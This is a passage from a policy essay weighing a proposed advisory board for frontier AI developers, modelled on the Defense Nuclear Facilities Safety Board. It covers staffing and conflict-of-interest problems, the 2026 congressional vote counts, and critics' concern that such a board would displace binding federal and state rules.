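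The last difficulty is finding people. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs and writes that the government does not have their talent or methods. A staff the size of the DNFSB's, 114 people in 2024, could assign about 23 people to each lab. But the board would have to compete for specialists with CAISI, the verifiers and the companies, which can pay far more than the government.

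Many of the best candidates for the board would have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The Cyber Safety Review Board had this problem when its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the review of Microsoft, a competitor. Gottheimer raised another constraint, that outside testing organizations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews. A board that advised the regulator would need fewer experts than one that tested models itself, since it would mainly check the regulator's reasoning, but it would still need a few who could tell when CAISI had run the wrong test.

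### The argument over binding rules

The best political argument for an advisory board is that Congress could create one without first agreeing on a licensing system. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats alone would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

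A president who rejects licensing might still sign a law that leaves every decision with his own officials. Congress could also put the board in a bill that has to pass, as it did with the DNFSB in 1988 and as Wiblin recommends for AI measures in general.

A board would also create a record of its advice and officials' answers. In August 2026, no response duty required a federal official to say publicly whether OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were good enough. If a board had asked, the Commerce Secretary would have had to say yes, say no, or admit to having no authority to decide. Any of these answers would have been useful, perhaps especially the last, because it would have shown Congress which power was missing. If something later went wrong, investigators and courts would know what officials had been told and when.

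Critics worry that Congress would create the board and then consider the problem solved. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set mandatory rules, require independent audits and avoid weakening strong state laws. They were criticizing voluntary agreements, but their argument also applies to an advisory board, because the regulator would still be free to do nothing.

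The DNFSB's history supports them. Congress created it in place of the stronger board that Senator Glenn wanted, and it is still advisory nearly four decades later. Glenn's bill might not have become law anyway. But once the Board existed, it argued against its own replacement, and its existence made a regulator seem less urgent.

How much regulation a board would displace depends on what would be politically possible without it. At the federal level, that may be very little while Trump is president. States, however, already have binding laws that could be lost. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state AI laws before the federal system that replaces them can work, and an advisory board would be tempting to offer in exchange. Congress can also create a board without touching state law, in which case the board would displace much less.
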